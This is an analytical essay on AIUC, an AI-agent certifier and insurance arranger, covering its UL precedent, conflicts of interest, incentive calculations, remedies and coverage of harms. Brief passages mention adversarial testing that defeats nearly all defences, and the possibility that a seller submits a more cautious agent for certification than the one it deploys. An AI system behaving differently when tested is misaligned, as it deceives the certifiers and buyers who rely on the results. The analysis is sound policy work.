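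The insurers kept much of their influence after they stopped funding UL. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, joined UL's board in 1909 and chaired it from 1921 to 1938. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent underwriters, had authority to review and approve UL's findings. The date when insurers lost control altogether is less clear. A later introduction to Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) describes UL as a non-profit that the National Board sponsored, which suggests a formal tie lasted well beyond 1917.

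By the end of the twentieth century UL was a large business. A company profile, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, reports sales of $351.5 million in 1997 and more than 14 billion UL marks on new products in 1998. UL had also lost some of its privileges. In 1988 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, set up a programme to recognise competing laboratories. A manufacturer can now have a rival laboratory test its product against a standard that UL wrote.

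In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company. Since 2022 it has consisted of two non-profits, one for research and one for standards, and a company, UL Solutions, for testing and certification. UL Solutions sold shares to the public in April 2024, raising about $950 million at a valuation of nearly $7 billion.

The separation between UL's three bodies is incomplete. Brady (2023) says in *129 Years* that they operate independently, but when he wrote this he was running the research body and chairing the standards body's board. Still, UL now assigns standards and certificates to different organisations, while AIUC handles both.

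### How the mark became hard to avoid

Insurers were the first to act on UL's findings. UL sent favourable reports to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and a property owner who installed listed equipment could hope for a lower premium. This put pressure on manufacturers through their customers, such as a mill owner who wanted cheaper cover and would ask for sprinklers his insurer trusted. When Merrill criticised some of the standard sprinklers, the manufacturers came to see him and began to improve their products.

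Other groups followed at very different speeds. The table gives an early example for each, though not necessarily the earliest.

| Who relied on UL | Early example | Years after the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Insurers' associations fund and use the first tests, 1894 | 0 |
| Code writers | UL helps the National Board develop building codes after the San Francisco earthquake, 1906 | 12 |
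| City officials | New York asks a UL engineer to report on pier fires, 1907 | 13 |
| Dealers | Bidders at a Brooklyn auction insist on listed electrical goods, 1922 | 28 |
| Federal agencies | The Coast Guard recognises UL as its official tester of life jackets, 1972 | 78 |
| City legislators | New York requires e-bikes to meet UL standards, 2023 | 129 |

Codes mattered because they reached people whom insurers could not. A landlord with little insurance might buy the cheapest wire, but a city inspector could refuse to approve the installation. The National Board was a pioneer of such codes, according to FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*. In 1914 it agreed with UL and the National Fire Protection Association, another body that insurers had formed, that UL alone would judge whether a device was suitable and all three would cooperate on rules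 for installing it.

By the early 1920s, dealers had learned to look for UL's approval. At a Brooklyn auction, a case of electrical receptacles sold for $10 per hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. The buyer found that UL had not listed them and complained. When the auctioneer put them up again, the highest bid was $4. A witness called most of the bidders "the cheapest kind of dealers", so they probably cared more about resale value than safety.

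UL's success also attracted forgers. UL and US customs officers later set up a programme against counterfeit marks, which led to the seizure of about 1.8 million products.

Some laws now require compliance with UL standards. New York's e-bike law does, and in 2023 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission made a UL standard mandatory for consumer products that contain button batteries. Trout and colleagues state that the law never required compliance, although codes and court decisions came to refer to the standards, but this is mostly true only of the early decades. New York's law accepts certificates from any accredited laboratory, so a city can require a private standard without giving its author a monopoly on testing.

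### AIUC's reading of the history

UL successfully wrote standards, tested products and issued labels for about a century, so AIUC can fairly cite it as a precedent for combining those jobs.

But UL did not sell insurance. Many competing companies sold the policies and supported UL jointly through their associations. Joint support dealt with the problem that if one insurer had paid for the tests alone, its rivals could have used the results for free. Trout and colleagues themselves describe insurers, standards bodies, code writers and public authorities working together, which is a precedent for cooperation among separate organisations.

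Another difference, which may matter more, is that fire insurers' customers were building owners, while UL judged the manufacturers of the wire inside the buildings. If UL failed the wire, the insurer kept its customer and had one less hazard to cover. AIUC both certified ElevenLabs' agents and arranged ElevenLabs' insurance, so if it had failed the agents, it would have lost the insurance business too.

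The factory mutuals are a closer precedent for combining standards, audits and insurance. These policyholder-owned insurers worked with UL on a study of fire-resistant columns that began by 1910. Their successor, FM, insures commercial property and has a certification arm, FM Approvals, which writes standards and tests products against them. One group can therefore write standards, test, certify and insure, and last. But FM pays claims from its own funds, and its policyholders mostly buy certified equipment, such as sprinklers, instead of making it. AIUC probably pays no claims on its announced policy, and the policyholder is the company it certified.

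### Weil's reading

One of Weil's two claims about UL is that it earned its authority while it answered to the underwriters, who paid for its mistakes. If UL approved a dangerous wire and a warehouse burned down, an insurer paid for the warehouse. There is good evidence that UL did answer to the underwriters. They sat on the councils that approved its findings, and *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) records that in May 1912 the National Board's president was still reporting on UL's work to the insurers' annual meeting.

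The timing fits less well. Brearley reports that UL went from issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1922. Most of those years came after the financial split, when manufacturers' fees supported UL. Shallcross's letter also suggests that insurers were reluctant to pay for UL's mistakes when this meant being sued over them.

Weil could plausibly reply that an insurance executive was chairing UL's board in 1922, and that this mattered more than who paid the fees. But since manufacturers paid and insurers supervised during the same period, UL's early success cannot show which of the two kept it honest.

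His other claim, that manufacturers' fees do little harm because buyers bear the risk, is reasonable for an electric iron but much less convincing for fire, which spreads to people who bought nothing. The Chicago fire of 1871 probably started in one barn, and it destroyed more than 17,500 buildings. In 1903, a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theater killed 602 people. The owners had bought extinguishers that contained little more than baking soda, and the audience could not have inspected them or chosen better ones.

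Insurers and code writers demanded safer equipment on behalf of outsiders. This helps Weil's case against relying on customers to make frontier developers careful, but it complicates his case for relying on insurers, because UL's label protected outsiders partly through public officials, who could reject equipment that lacked the label.

### Did the standards reduce electrical fires?

Trout and colleagues write that UL's standards save lives, citing figures on arc-fault circuit interrupters. An electric arc is a spark that jumps a gap, for example inside a damaged cord, and can ignite whatever is nearby. The interrupter detects the irregular current and cuts the power. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code required the devices starting with its 1999 edition. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000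 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

That is a fall of about 27%, but the interrupters can explain only part of it. Engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. If they prevented exactly half, and all homes faced the same risk, about 54% of homes would have needed them by 2019 to explain the whole fall. But the code applied mainly to new wiring, at first only in bedrooms, and most American homes were built before it took effect. The engineers' estimate was also a judgement about what the devices could do rather than a measurement of fires prevented.

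Underwriters Laboratories reports in its history that American fires of all kinds fell by 21.6% between 2004 and 2013, so electrical fires were part of a wider decline. Over the same years, owners replaced old wiring and appliances, smoke alarms helped people put out small fires before calling the fire brigade, and fire departments changed how they recorded causes. Some of the newer wiring and alarms also met UL standards, so UL may have helped reduce fires in ways unrelated to interrupters.

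In UL's favour, the number of homes grew, so the risk per home fell by more than 27%. A better test would compare fires in homes of the same age and size, with and without interrupters. The national totals are consistent with UL's standards having helped, but they do not measure by how much.

### Two failures

UL's most serious documented error involved asbestos, the material in its first test. UL's authorised history acknowledges that UL, the National Board and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in housing and schools. It later proved deadly to people who inhaled it during mining, manufacture or removal. The history adds that asbestos also saved many lives by resisting fire, which may well be true.

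UL tested whether the material would burn, and its tests were accurate. Fire insurers paid when a building burned down, but not when a worker developed lung disease decades later, so they had little financial reason to ask about the dust. Anyone relying on an insurer's standard needs to know which losses the insurer pays for, because the insurer may have overlooked the others.

In the other failure, a manufacturer deceived UL. Federal Pacific Electric made circuit breakers, which are supposed to cut the power when too much current flows, before the wires overheat. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings through deceptive practices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission investigated, but closed the case in 1983 without determining whether the breakers were dangerous, because further testing would have been too expensive. So even a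 certifier with decades of experience and regular factory inspections can be fooled. The seller of an AI agent could similarly submit a more cautious version for testing than the one its customers use.

### Electrical products and AI agents

The table compares UL's first three decades with AIUC in 2026.

| | UL, 1894 to the 1920s | AIUC | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Insurers could not judge a new technology | The same | Yes |
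| Work | Standards, tests and labels | Standards, tests, certificates and arranging insurance | In part |
| Funding | Insurers jointly, then manufacturers | Investors and presumably the sellers of agents | Only for the later years |
| Who buys the insurance | The owner of the property | The seller of the certified agent | No |
| The product after testing | Usually the same design for years | May change within weeks | Mostly no |
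| Losses to learn from | Frequent fires | Few claims, if any | No |
| One cause, many losses | Fires that spread across a city | Defects in a shared model | Yes |

Insurers could learn from fires because fires were so common. American fire losses came to nearly $500 million in 1921, according to a speech by UL's vice-president, Alvah Small. If a type of wire was dangerous, reports of fires would soon accumulate, and UL published such reports in a monthly journal for its engineers. AIUC does not yet have a comparable record.

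Early electrical technology kept changing. In 1923 the *New York Times* estimated that manufacturers submitted perhaps a thousand new devices to UL's electrical department each year. But once UL had tested a fuse, the next fuse of the same design would melt at about the same current, and an inspector could check this at the factory. An AI agent, however, may behave differently as soon as its seller replaces the underlying model. UL's fire-door standard has reached its 21st edition in about 120 years, an average of about one edition every six years, whereas AIUC revises its standard every quarter.

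UL's work on burglar alarms and safes resembles AI testing more closely than its work on wire does, because burglars look for weaknesses and can reuse and share the ones they find. UL's engineers had to think like burglars, much as AIUC's testers pose as dishonest customers. UL's record with alarms may therefore be a better guide than its record with fire doors to how long an AI certificate stays useful.

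The speed of AI progress also makes the later stages of UL's rise harder to repeat. Arc-fault interrupters took about four years to get from UL's first investigation to the electrical code, which is fast for a building rule. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 4,000-fold in four years. A code written for today's agents could be obsolete before any inspector enforced it. For now AIUC lacks the inspectors who made UL's label hard to avoid, so it has to rely mainly on corporate buyers to demand its certificate.

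## Conflicts of interest when one firm writes, tests, certifies and insures

The company that builds an AI agent pays AIUC to certify it, as AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, confirmed in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. The host, Nathan Labenz, who is an investor in AIUC, guessed that the yearly fee runs from five figures into six, and Kvist called that range broadly correct. Kvist added that companies that want a certificate often want insurance too. AIUC can therefore earn both certification fees and insurance income from a client while deciding whether that client passes.

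Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that this vertical integration creates a conflict of interest at every step. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI systems, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that his objection applies however AIUC's insurance business is structured. Zeltser makes a similar case in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He asks who defines a certificate's scope, who selects the auditor, and how the chain of incentives affects a firm that combines all of AIUC's roles, from the standard to the insurance. He considers the incentive chain the most important of these issues and, as Weil does with IVOs, compares it to credit rating.

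AIUC seems to accept part of the principle. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that "functionally independent" people review high-risk AI systems in banks. These are people separate from those who develop and operate the system. AIUC doesn't build agents, so it can claim to meet that test. But a reviewer who is separate from the developer's engineers may still depend on the developer for income.

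### Where the conflicts arise

#### A stricter standard has fewer customers

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 sellers of agents could meet a moderate version of AIUC-1 and 80 could meet a strict one. If each paid $50,000 for certification, the moderate version would bring in $10 million a year and the strict one $4 million. AIUC would have to charge two and a half times as much for the strict certificate to earn the same. It might eventually be able to, because a certificate that few companies can get is more useful to a buyer, but until then it would be turning away most of its market.

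Dattani regards the commercial pressure as healthy. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that insurers don't want requirements so onerous that nobody buys cover, or lax ones, because they pay the claims. AIUC is fully subject to the pressure against onerous requirements because it earns money from every sale, but the carrier bears most of the pressure against lax ones.

The corporate security chiefs who advise AIUC push in the other direction. They buy agents and would have to deal with the damage if one failed, so they have good reason to want a strict standard. They are probably the strongest check on AIUC at this stage, though their role is only advisory.

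#### A failed test puts later income at risk

AIUC checks a company against the standard before signing a one-year contract with it, so the first year's fee may be safe even if the agent does badly. A failure would still put at risk AIUC's commission on the insurance and its fee for the second year, when the client can decide not to recertify.

Testers have a great deal of discretion over what counts as a failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Labenz cited, human testers eventually got past essentially every defence they faced. If that is generally true, AIUC cannot require that no attack ever succeed, because no agent would pass. It has to decide which successful attacks matter and how long to keep trying. Kvist conceded that there is no neat rule for when to stop, and said the market ultimately settles how much assurance people will pay for. That answer is realistic, but the companies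 selling the agents are the ones who pay AIUC.

AIUC may also be judging its own work. Its smallest client had two or three employees when they started, and Dattani said AIUC worked closely with them to put safeguards in place and fix the problems its tests had found. A tester who then failed the client's agent would be criticising his colleagues' work as well as losing a customer. Mindgard adds that AIUC does not publicly document a grace period or a procedure for repairs after a failed test. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether extra time given to a client is reasonable or a favour.

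#### AIUC approves the auditors

AIUC accredits the auditors itself, and it gave Sensiba provisional accreditation before it finished checking the firm's work. Zeltser points out that other frameworks rely on outside authorities, such as accredited certification bodies for ISO 42001 and the accountants' institute for SOC 2.

Auditors depend on both their clients and AIUC, and both have an interest in good results. If an auditor found fault with most of the agents it examined, it would lose clients and AIUC would lose certificates and renewals, so AIUC would have a commercial reason to prefer a more lenient firm. There is no public evidence that AIUC has punished a strict auditor, and a careless one could badly embarrass it. But nobody outside AIUC is responsible for distinguishing strict auditors from careless ones.

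This kind of accreditation is not unusual. The International Business Aviation Council (IBAC) accredits the auditors for its own ground-handling standard and tells companies to choose an auditor and agree the fee themselves. Unlike IBAC, AIUC also runs tests, issues certificates and arranges insurance for the companies that pass.

#### The client picks the auditor and the scope

Auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and he thinks the same could happen to the document review in an AIUC-1 audit. AIUC's own technical tests limit the damage, because an agent's resistance to attack doesn't depend on how lenient the auditor is.

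The client's choice of scope may matter more. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the client decides what counts as one and which tools, data flows and settings the certificate covers. A client might get a certificate for a support agent that can only read a customer's account, then sell a version that can also issue refunds, possibly under the same name.

AIUC evidently knows how to define the scope of an assessment. Its advice to the Financial Stability Board defines an AI agent and lists what an assessment should record, such as the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, spending limits and points where a human must approve an action. It also lists the changes that should trigger a new assessment. If every public AIUC-1 certificate included the same details, buyers could check whether the version on sale was the one AIUC had tested.

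#### Companies help write the test they take

Mindgard lists ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on AIUC-1, and ElevenLabs was the first company to earn the certificate. Kvist said the founding technical contributors included the coding company Cognition, as well as Intercom and Ada, which sell customer-service agents. According to Dattani, the companies AIUC certifies tell it about safeguards that work well for them, and AIUC incorporates these into the standard.

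AIUC needs this advice because the people who run agents know how those agents fail. But a contributor can steer the standard towards safeguards it already has. Suppose a large seller records every tool call its agent makes, and a small rival would have to spend $200,000 to do the same. The large seller gains if AIUC makes such records mandatory, whether or not they prevent many accidents. It can also argue against requirements that its product would fail. Companies that sell safeguards and tests advise AIUC too, and they gain customers when a requirement mentions their kind of product.

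Industry experts write most technical standards, so conflicts of interest are common. The usual protection is a balanced committee with published procedures and a right of appeal. Buyers such as JPMorgan Chase give AIUC some balance, but AIUC decides the final wording of its standard.

#### An Anthropic co-founder is an investor

Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, invested in AIUC's $15 million seed round in July 2025, according to Mindgard. Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC* reports that Kvist was Anthropic's first hire for product and sales strategy. Neither fact shows that Anthropic influences AIUC, and an investor in one seed round has limited power.

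An Anthropic founder's stake in AIUC is fairly harmless while AIUC certifies only agents, not the underlying models. It would matter more if AIUC assessed Anthropic's own agents. Kvist said on the podcast that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a system and not just a model, and that model developers are moving quickly into the market for agents. AIUC has already certified Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. If it certified both, it would be judging two competitors while partly owned by a founder of one of them. A policy that excluded failures of the underlying model would raise a similar problem, because someone would have to decide whether Anthropic's model or the seller's software had caused the loss. AIUC could address these conflicts by disclosing investors' interests on each certificate and keeping those investors out of the decision.

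### AIUC's reply

AIUC's founders answer the comparison with credit rating by saying that AIUC has money at stake. Kvist told Labenz that Moody's, the rating agency, had nothing to lose in the financial crisis except trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent (MGA) and its pay would depend on the carriers' profit from the policies it wrote, so large losses would mean little or no pay. Kvist added that after large losses the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

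Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC operates in this role and that the specialist insurer Beazley is one of the carriers backing it. AIUC's income may include contingent commission. The actuarial consultancy Milliman notes that contracts between MGAs and insurers frequently include profit shares or commission rates that vary with losses, so the founders are describing a normal arrangement.

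The reply is somewhat persuasive. Trout and colleagues argue that firms selling AI assurance generally lack a financial stake proportionate to the risks they assess. An auditor on a flat fee earns the same whether or not the AI agent later fails, while an MGA with contingent commission earns less if the AI agent fails.

But a financial stake does not guarantee good judgement. Before 2008, the insurer AIG promised to pay if certain mortgage securities defaulted. It misjudged those securities despite having enormous sums at risk, and needed a government rescue. Kvist's comparison also leaves out certificates sold without insurance. Dattani said on the podcast that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that some low-risk products may not need insurance. When a client buys only the certificate, AIUC faces no insurance losses and, like Moody's, mainly risks its reputation.

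### How much AIUC loses on a bad client

The strength of the reply depends on how large AIUC's stake is compared with its income from the client. AIUC has not published its contracts, so all the following figures are invented.

A careless seller pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and pays a $100,000 insurance premium. Its agent is expected to cause $150,000 in claims a year. The carrier pays AIUC a 20% commission on the premium, plus a contingent commission of 20% of the profit on the whole pool of policies AIUC writes. The rest of the pool is profitable.

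The carrier receives $100,000, pays $20,000 in commission and expects to pay $150,000 in claims, so it expects to lose $70,000 on this client. AIUC receives $70,000, made up of the $50,000 fee and the $20,000 commission. The carrier's loss lowers the pool's profit, which reduces AIUC's contingent commission by 20% of the loss, or $14,000. AIUC still gains $56,000, before the cost of its tests, by certifying a client on which the carrier expects to lose money.

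The table shows how the result changes with the terms.

| Invented case | AIUC's expected gain from certifying the client |
|---|---|
| Careless seller, terms as above | $56,000 |
| Same seller, but the pool is already making a loss and pays no contingent commission | $70,000 |
| Same seller buys the certificate without insurance | $50,000 |
| Same seller, but AIUC keeps the $50,000 fee even if the agent fails | $6,000 |
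| Same seller, and AIUC repays the carrier 10% of its claims | $44,000 |
| Same seller, and AIUC repays about 47% of its claims | About zero |
| Careful seller with expected claims of $40,000 | $78,000 |

The founders are right that AIUC has a financial incentive to make its clients more careful. It earns $22,000 more from the careful seller than from the careless one, so it could profitably spend up to that amount helping a careless client improve. But if the client refuses to improve, AIUC still earns more by certifying it than by turning it away.

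In the row where AIUC keeps its fee whether or not the agent passes, passing it is worth only $6,000 to AIUC in the first year, and modest harm to its reputation would outweigh that. The pressure to pass the agent seems to come from the next year's $50,000, which depends on keeping the client happy. A multi-year contract that required payment regardless of the results would reduce that pressure, but it would also make it harder for a dissatisfied client to leave.

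Contingent commission normally can't fall below zero, so once the pool is making a loss, another bad client costs AIUC nothing and AIUC has more reason to certify it. Some contracts deal with this by carrying losses forward into later years.

#### When AIUC repays part of the claims

If AIUC had to repay 10% of the careless seller's claims, it would pay $15,000. It would recover $3,000 of that, because the carrier's loss would be smaller and would reduce AIUC's contingent commission by less. AIUC's gain would fall from $56,000 to $44,000. It would have to repay almost half the claims before the client became unprofitable.

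The share has to be that high because the certification fee subsidises the bad policy. The seller pays $150,000 in total and causes $150,000 of expected claims, so even a single company that collected all the money and paid every claim would lose roughly nothing beyond its own costs. For insurance to make a certifier strict, the certification fee should be small compared with the premium or go to somebody else.

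#### When the carrier can withdraw

Kvist's other threat, that insurers would abandon AIUC, could be much more powerful. Suppose AIUC earns $2 million a year from its work for the carrier and would need two years to find a replacement. Losing the carrier would cost AIUC $4 million. If certifying the careless seller raised the chance of that loss by more than 1.4 percentage points, the expected cost would exceed the $56,000 gain.

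The carrier would have to notice the leniency, however. In a pool of 100 clients who each pay $100,000, expected claims would be 40% of premiums if every client were careful. Replacing one with the careless seller would raise the figure to 41.1%, a change the carrier could easily mistake for bad luck. If half of the clients were careless, claims would reach 95% of premiums, and the carrier would lose $1.5 million after commission. The threat of withdrawal therefore works well against general leniency but does little to prevent an occasional favour, such as one for a famous client whose name would help AIUC sell certificates.

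Insurers show some signs of taking the threat seriously. *Managing General Agents Seen Responding to Changing Demands, Scrutiny* (2026) reports rating agency AM Best's view that insurers are becoming more selective about which managing general agents (MGAs) they support and care more about steady underwriting results than growth. But ProgramBusiness' *Managing General Agents’ Expanding Role Brings Both Opportunities and Risks* (2025) relays a warning from S&P Global that MGAs' rapid growth has raised the risk of lax underwriting and misaligned interests.

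The carrier may also have little of its own money at stake. Bolivar explains in *MGA boom raises operational and credit exposure for US fronting insurers* that reinsurers absorb most of the risk in many MGA programmes. If that is the case here, the reinsurers have the main reason to end the arrangement, and they are a step further from AIUC's test results than the carrier is.

### Experience with other paid judges

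The best evidence on paid auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the state regulator.

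The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided nearly 500 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but measurements by the researchers' engineers showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. These more honest audits also led factories in that group to reduce their pollution.

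The Gujarat study is strong evidence that auditors can become useless when the client picks and pays them, and that a regulator can fix this. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the regulator introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat measurements together. The effect may also differ in size for AIUC. Audits in Gujarat were cheap, and many factories seem to have wanted little more than a favourable report, whereas large companies read AIUC's certificates and may test the agents themselves.

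Repeat measurements would be easy to make on AI agents. A second tester could run the same prompts on the same version of an agent many times and compare the failure rates with AIUC's. A large difference would be hard to explain away. At a factory, emissions change between visits, so a repeat reading can differ from the auditor's even if the auditor was honest.

#### Competition among credit-rating agencies

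*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so the paper compares ratings across industries with more and less competition. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

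The finding is uncertain because Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings were higher for other reasons.

If Becker and Milbourn are right, the quality of AIUC's certificates could fall when it gets a serious rival. A seller whose agent fails AIUC's tests now has few other places to get a comparable certificate. If there were two or three certifiers, the seller could ask each one how strict it would be. AIUC-1 auditors already compete with each other in this way.

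#### Ship classification societies

An arrangement in marine insurance resembles AIUC's even more closely. Classification societies write technical rules for ships, inspect the ships and assign each one a class. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Insurers commonly make cover conditional on the ship keeping its class, much as AIUC says insurers offer cover to companies that earn its certificate. The oldest society, Lloyd's Register, began in 1760 as a service for underwriters who wanted to know the condition of the ships they insured. Owners' fees later came to support it.

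The system has lasted for centuries, which suggests that a certifier can have some value even when the owner pays it. Its known weakness is that an owner facing expensive repairs can switch to a more lenient society. The oil tanker *Erika* changed societies in 1998 and broke up off the French coast in December 1999. French courts later held RINA, the Italian society that had certified it, partly responsible. The case shows that societies can err badly and be held responsible, but one wreck is little evidence of how often owners' fees distort inspections.

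The industry responded with two protections that AIUC could imitate. The leading societies agreed to share a ship's inspection record when it changes society, so that an owner can't avoid outstanding repairs by switching. Port authorities in Europe and elsewhere also inspect visiting ships, and some publish how often they detain the ships each society has certified, so a society with many detained ships gets a bad reputation. AI agents have no equivalent of a port inspector, so outsiders rarely learn that a certified agent has failed unless a customer sues or a journalist writes about it.

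### Remedies

The table sets out six remedies and how far AIUC had adopted them by late 2026, as far as public accounts show.

| Remedy | Conflict it would reduce | AIUC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside accreditation | AIUC approves its own auditors and checks its own tests | Not adopted; AIUC accredits the auditors |
| Random assignment of auditors | Sellers look for a lenient auditor | Not adopted; the seller chooses |
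| Pooled fees | A lenient judge earns more from repeat business | Not adopted; each client pays for itself |
| Published failures and losses | Outsiders can't tell whether certificates are accurate | Recommends sharing incident data, but does not seem to publish its own record |
| Retained risk | AIUC gains from a client that costs the carrier money | Partly adopted, if its pay depends on claims as the founders described |
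| A separate owner of the standard | A stricter standard sells fewer certificates | Not adopted; outsiders advise, and the accountants' institute has joined in a combined product |

#### Accreditation and assignment

Some owners of standards require outside approval of their auditors. The Aluminium Stewardship Initiative's *Auditors and Specialists* bases its requirements for audit firms on recognised standards such as ISO/IEC 17021, which covers bodies that certify management systems. AIUC could do the same and keep its own training and witness audits. The main benefit would be that an auditor could report a poor result without risking its entire authority to work.

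Accrediting the auditors would leave AIUC's own tests unchecked, so an outside body would also have to accredit AIUC as a certifier. AIUC would then probably have to change its business, because ISO's rules stop certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify. It would have to let another firm help small companies install their safeguards, which would remove one of the clearer conflicts but make the process slower and more expensive for those companies.

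Random assignment of auditors is the remedy with the best evidence, although that evidence is for a package of reforms that included it. AIUC could easily assign its accredited auditors by lot and rotate them every few years. Sellers would lose the convenience of using the firm that already handles their SOC 2 report, and a new auditor would need time to understand the product. The larger difficulty is that there is only one technical tester. To apply the Gujarat reform to technical testing, where it matters most, AIUC would have to share its scenarios with several laboratories and let somebody else choose which laboratory to use.

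#### Pooled fees

In a pooled system, sellers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the fund would pay for the tests whatever the result. A tester's income would then no longer depend on satisfying a particular client. This works best when sellers cannot leave the fund. The law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit, whereas a seller unhappy with AIUC's fund could drop the certificate. A voluntary fund might therefore still be under pressure to keep its members happy.

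Insurers could pay into the fund instead, as they once did for Underwriters Laboratories. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers support a joint research body for AI safety, similar to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. Such a body would not depend on customers renewing. But each insurer would be tempted to let the others pay, and insurers have issued few AI policies, so they may not yet earn enough from them to support it.

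#### Publishing failures and losses

AIUC could publish its record without asking anyone else to change. Useful figures would include the share of agents that failed the first round of tests, the failures found in quarterly retests, the number of certificates it has suspended, and the insurance claims on certified agents. A simple pass rate would be less informative because AIUC helps clients repair their agents until they pass.

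Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents and want regulators to encourage or require carriers to report totals such as premiums and loss ratios. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC goes further for individual systems, recommending that assessments record open findings, their severity, repairs and whether the system is approved, restricted or suspended. AIUC could apply that advice to its own certificates, leaving out details that would help attackers.

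Test failures would reveal a lenient certifier sooner than claims data would, provided that an outsider repeated some of the tests. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones produce a claim each year. An analyst would need to observe about 430 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would also need to allow for sellers' size, product and existing safeguards, because careful sellers may be more likely to seek a certificate.

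#### Retained risk

Dattani explained that AIUC leaves the claims to established insurers because they spread risk across many lines of business and can pay reliably. That is a sensible reason not to become a full carrier, and policyholders are better off relying on a large insurer's balance sheet than on a start-up's. But AIUC could still keep a small share of each claim. A 10% share of a $5 million claim would be $500,000, which a company that had raised $40 million could afford once or twice.

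The earlier calculation suggests that such a share of each claim would be too small to make AIUC refuse a profitable client, so it would have to be combined with lower certification fees or a credible threat of withdrawal. It would also create a new conflict, because a certifier that pays part of each claim has a reason to find, after an accident, that the policyholder had stopped meeting the standard. The carrier or an outside expert should therefore decide disputed claims, using test records that AIUC could not alter afterwards.

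#### A separate owner for the standard

In AIUC's own report, Trout and colleagues recommend that advisory bodies and risk modellers write standards and accredit auditors. They ask carriers and MGAs only to take account of those standards and audits when they write policies. If AIUC is an MGA, it combines the two roles that the report separates.

A less drastic step would be for an outside body to supervise how AIUC writes the standard. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that develop standards, and under its *Audit Requirement* each must be audited at least once every five years. The developer pays for the audit, so even this check involves a paying client, but the developer can't keep its accreditation without it.

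Separation would slow AIUC down somewhat. It can revise AIUC-1 every quarter partly because one company makes the final decision, and a committee of insurers, sellers and buyers might take a year to agree on a response to a new attack. AIUC could keep drafting the technical requirements and let an independent board set the benchmarks an agent must reach and approve any reduction in them. The board could include buyers and representatives of the public, but nobody whose own product was seeking a certificate. AIUC could then add a new attack to its tests within days, but it could not lower the pass mark without the board's approval when too many of its customers failed.

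## Which harms the standard and the policy reach

AIUC-1 and the policies now on sale deal mainly with routine losses, which come from one agent's mistakes, such as the discount Air Canada's chatbot invented. AI agents can also cause two other kinds of harm. Shared-cause losses hit many businesses at once because their agents depend on the same model, cloud service or software. Catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control, could cost more than private insurers could pay.

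| | Routine losses | Shared-cause losses | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AIUC-1 test for them? | Yes, mostly every three months | Faults in the certified agent, but not in the model beneath it | It asks for guardrails but requires no outside test of them |
| Would a policy pay? | Yes, if it names the error, up to its limit | Perhaps not if the model was at fault; otherwise up to a limit that many victims might share | Almost nothing |
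| Who bears the rest? | The seller, the business using the agent or its customers | Mostly the sellers and the businesses using the agents | Victims and governments |

### Routine losses

LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a restatement of the January 2026 version, lists 49 requirements, six of which call for tests by qualified outsiders. The testers attack the agent and look for hallucinations, unsafe tool calls, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job and anything else the seller has classed as high-risk. Most of these errors lead to an annoyed customer and a modest claim. They also suit insurance well, because when one shop's agent misquotes a price, the cause is usually unrelated to any other shop's agent.

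Such errors may be getting rarer relative to how much people use AI. AIUC's index of reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are getting more expensive.

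Hallucinations can already lead to a lawsuit for more than these policies cover. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements about it in AI-written search summaries. AIUC-1 tests for this kind of error, but according to CSIS, AIUC offers each customer at most $50 million in coverage, less than half the damages sought.

### Exclusions, explicit cover and limits in 2026

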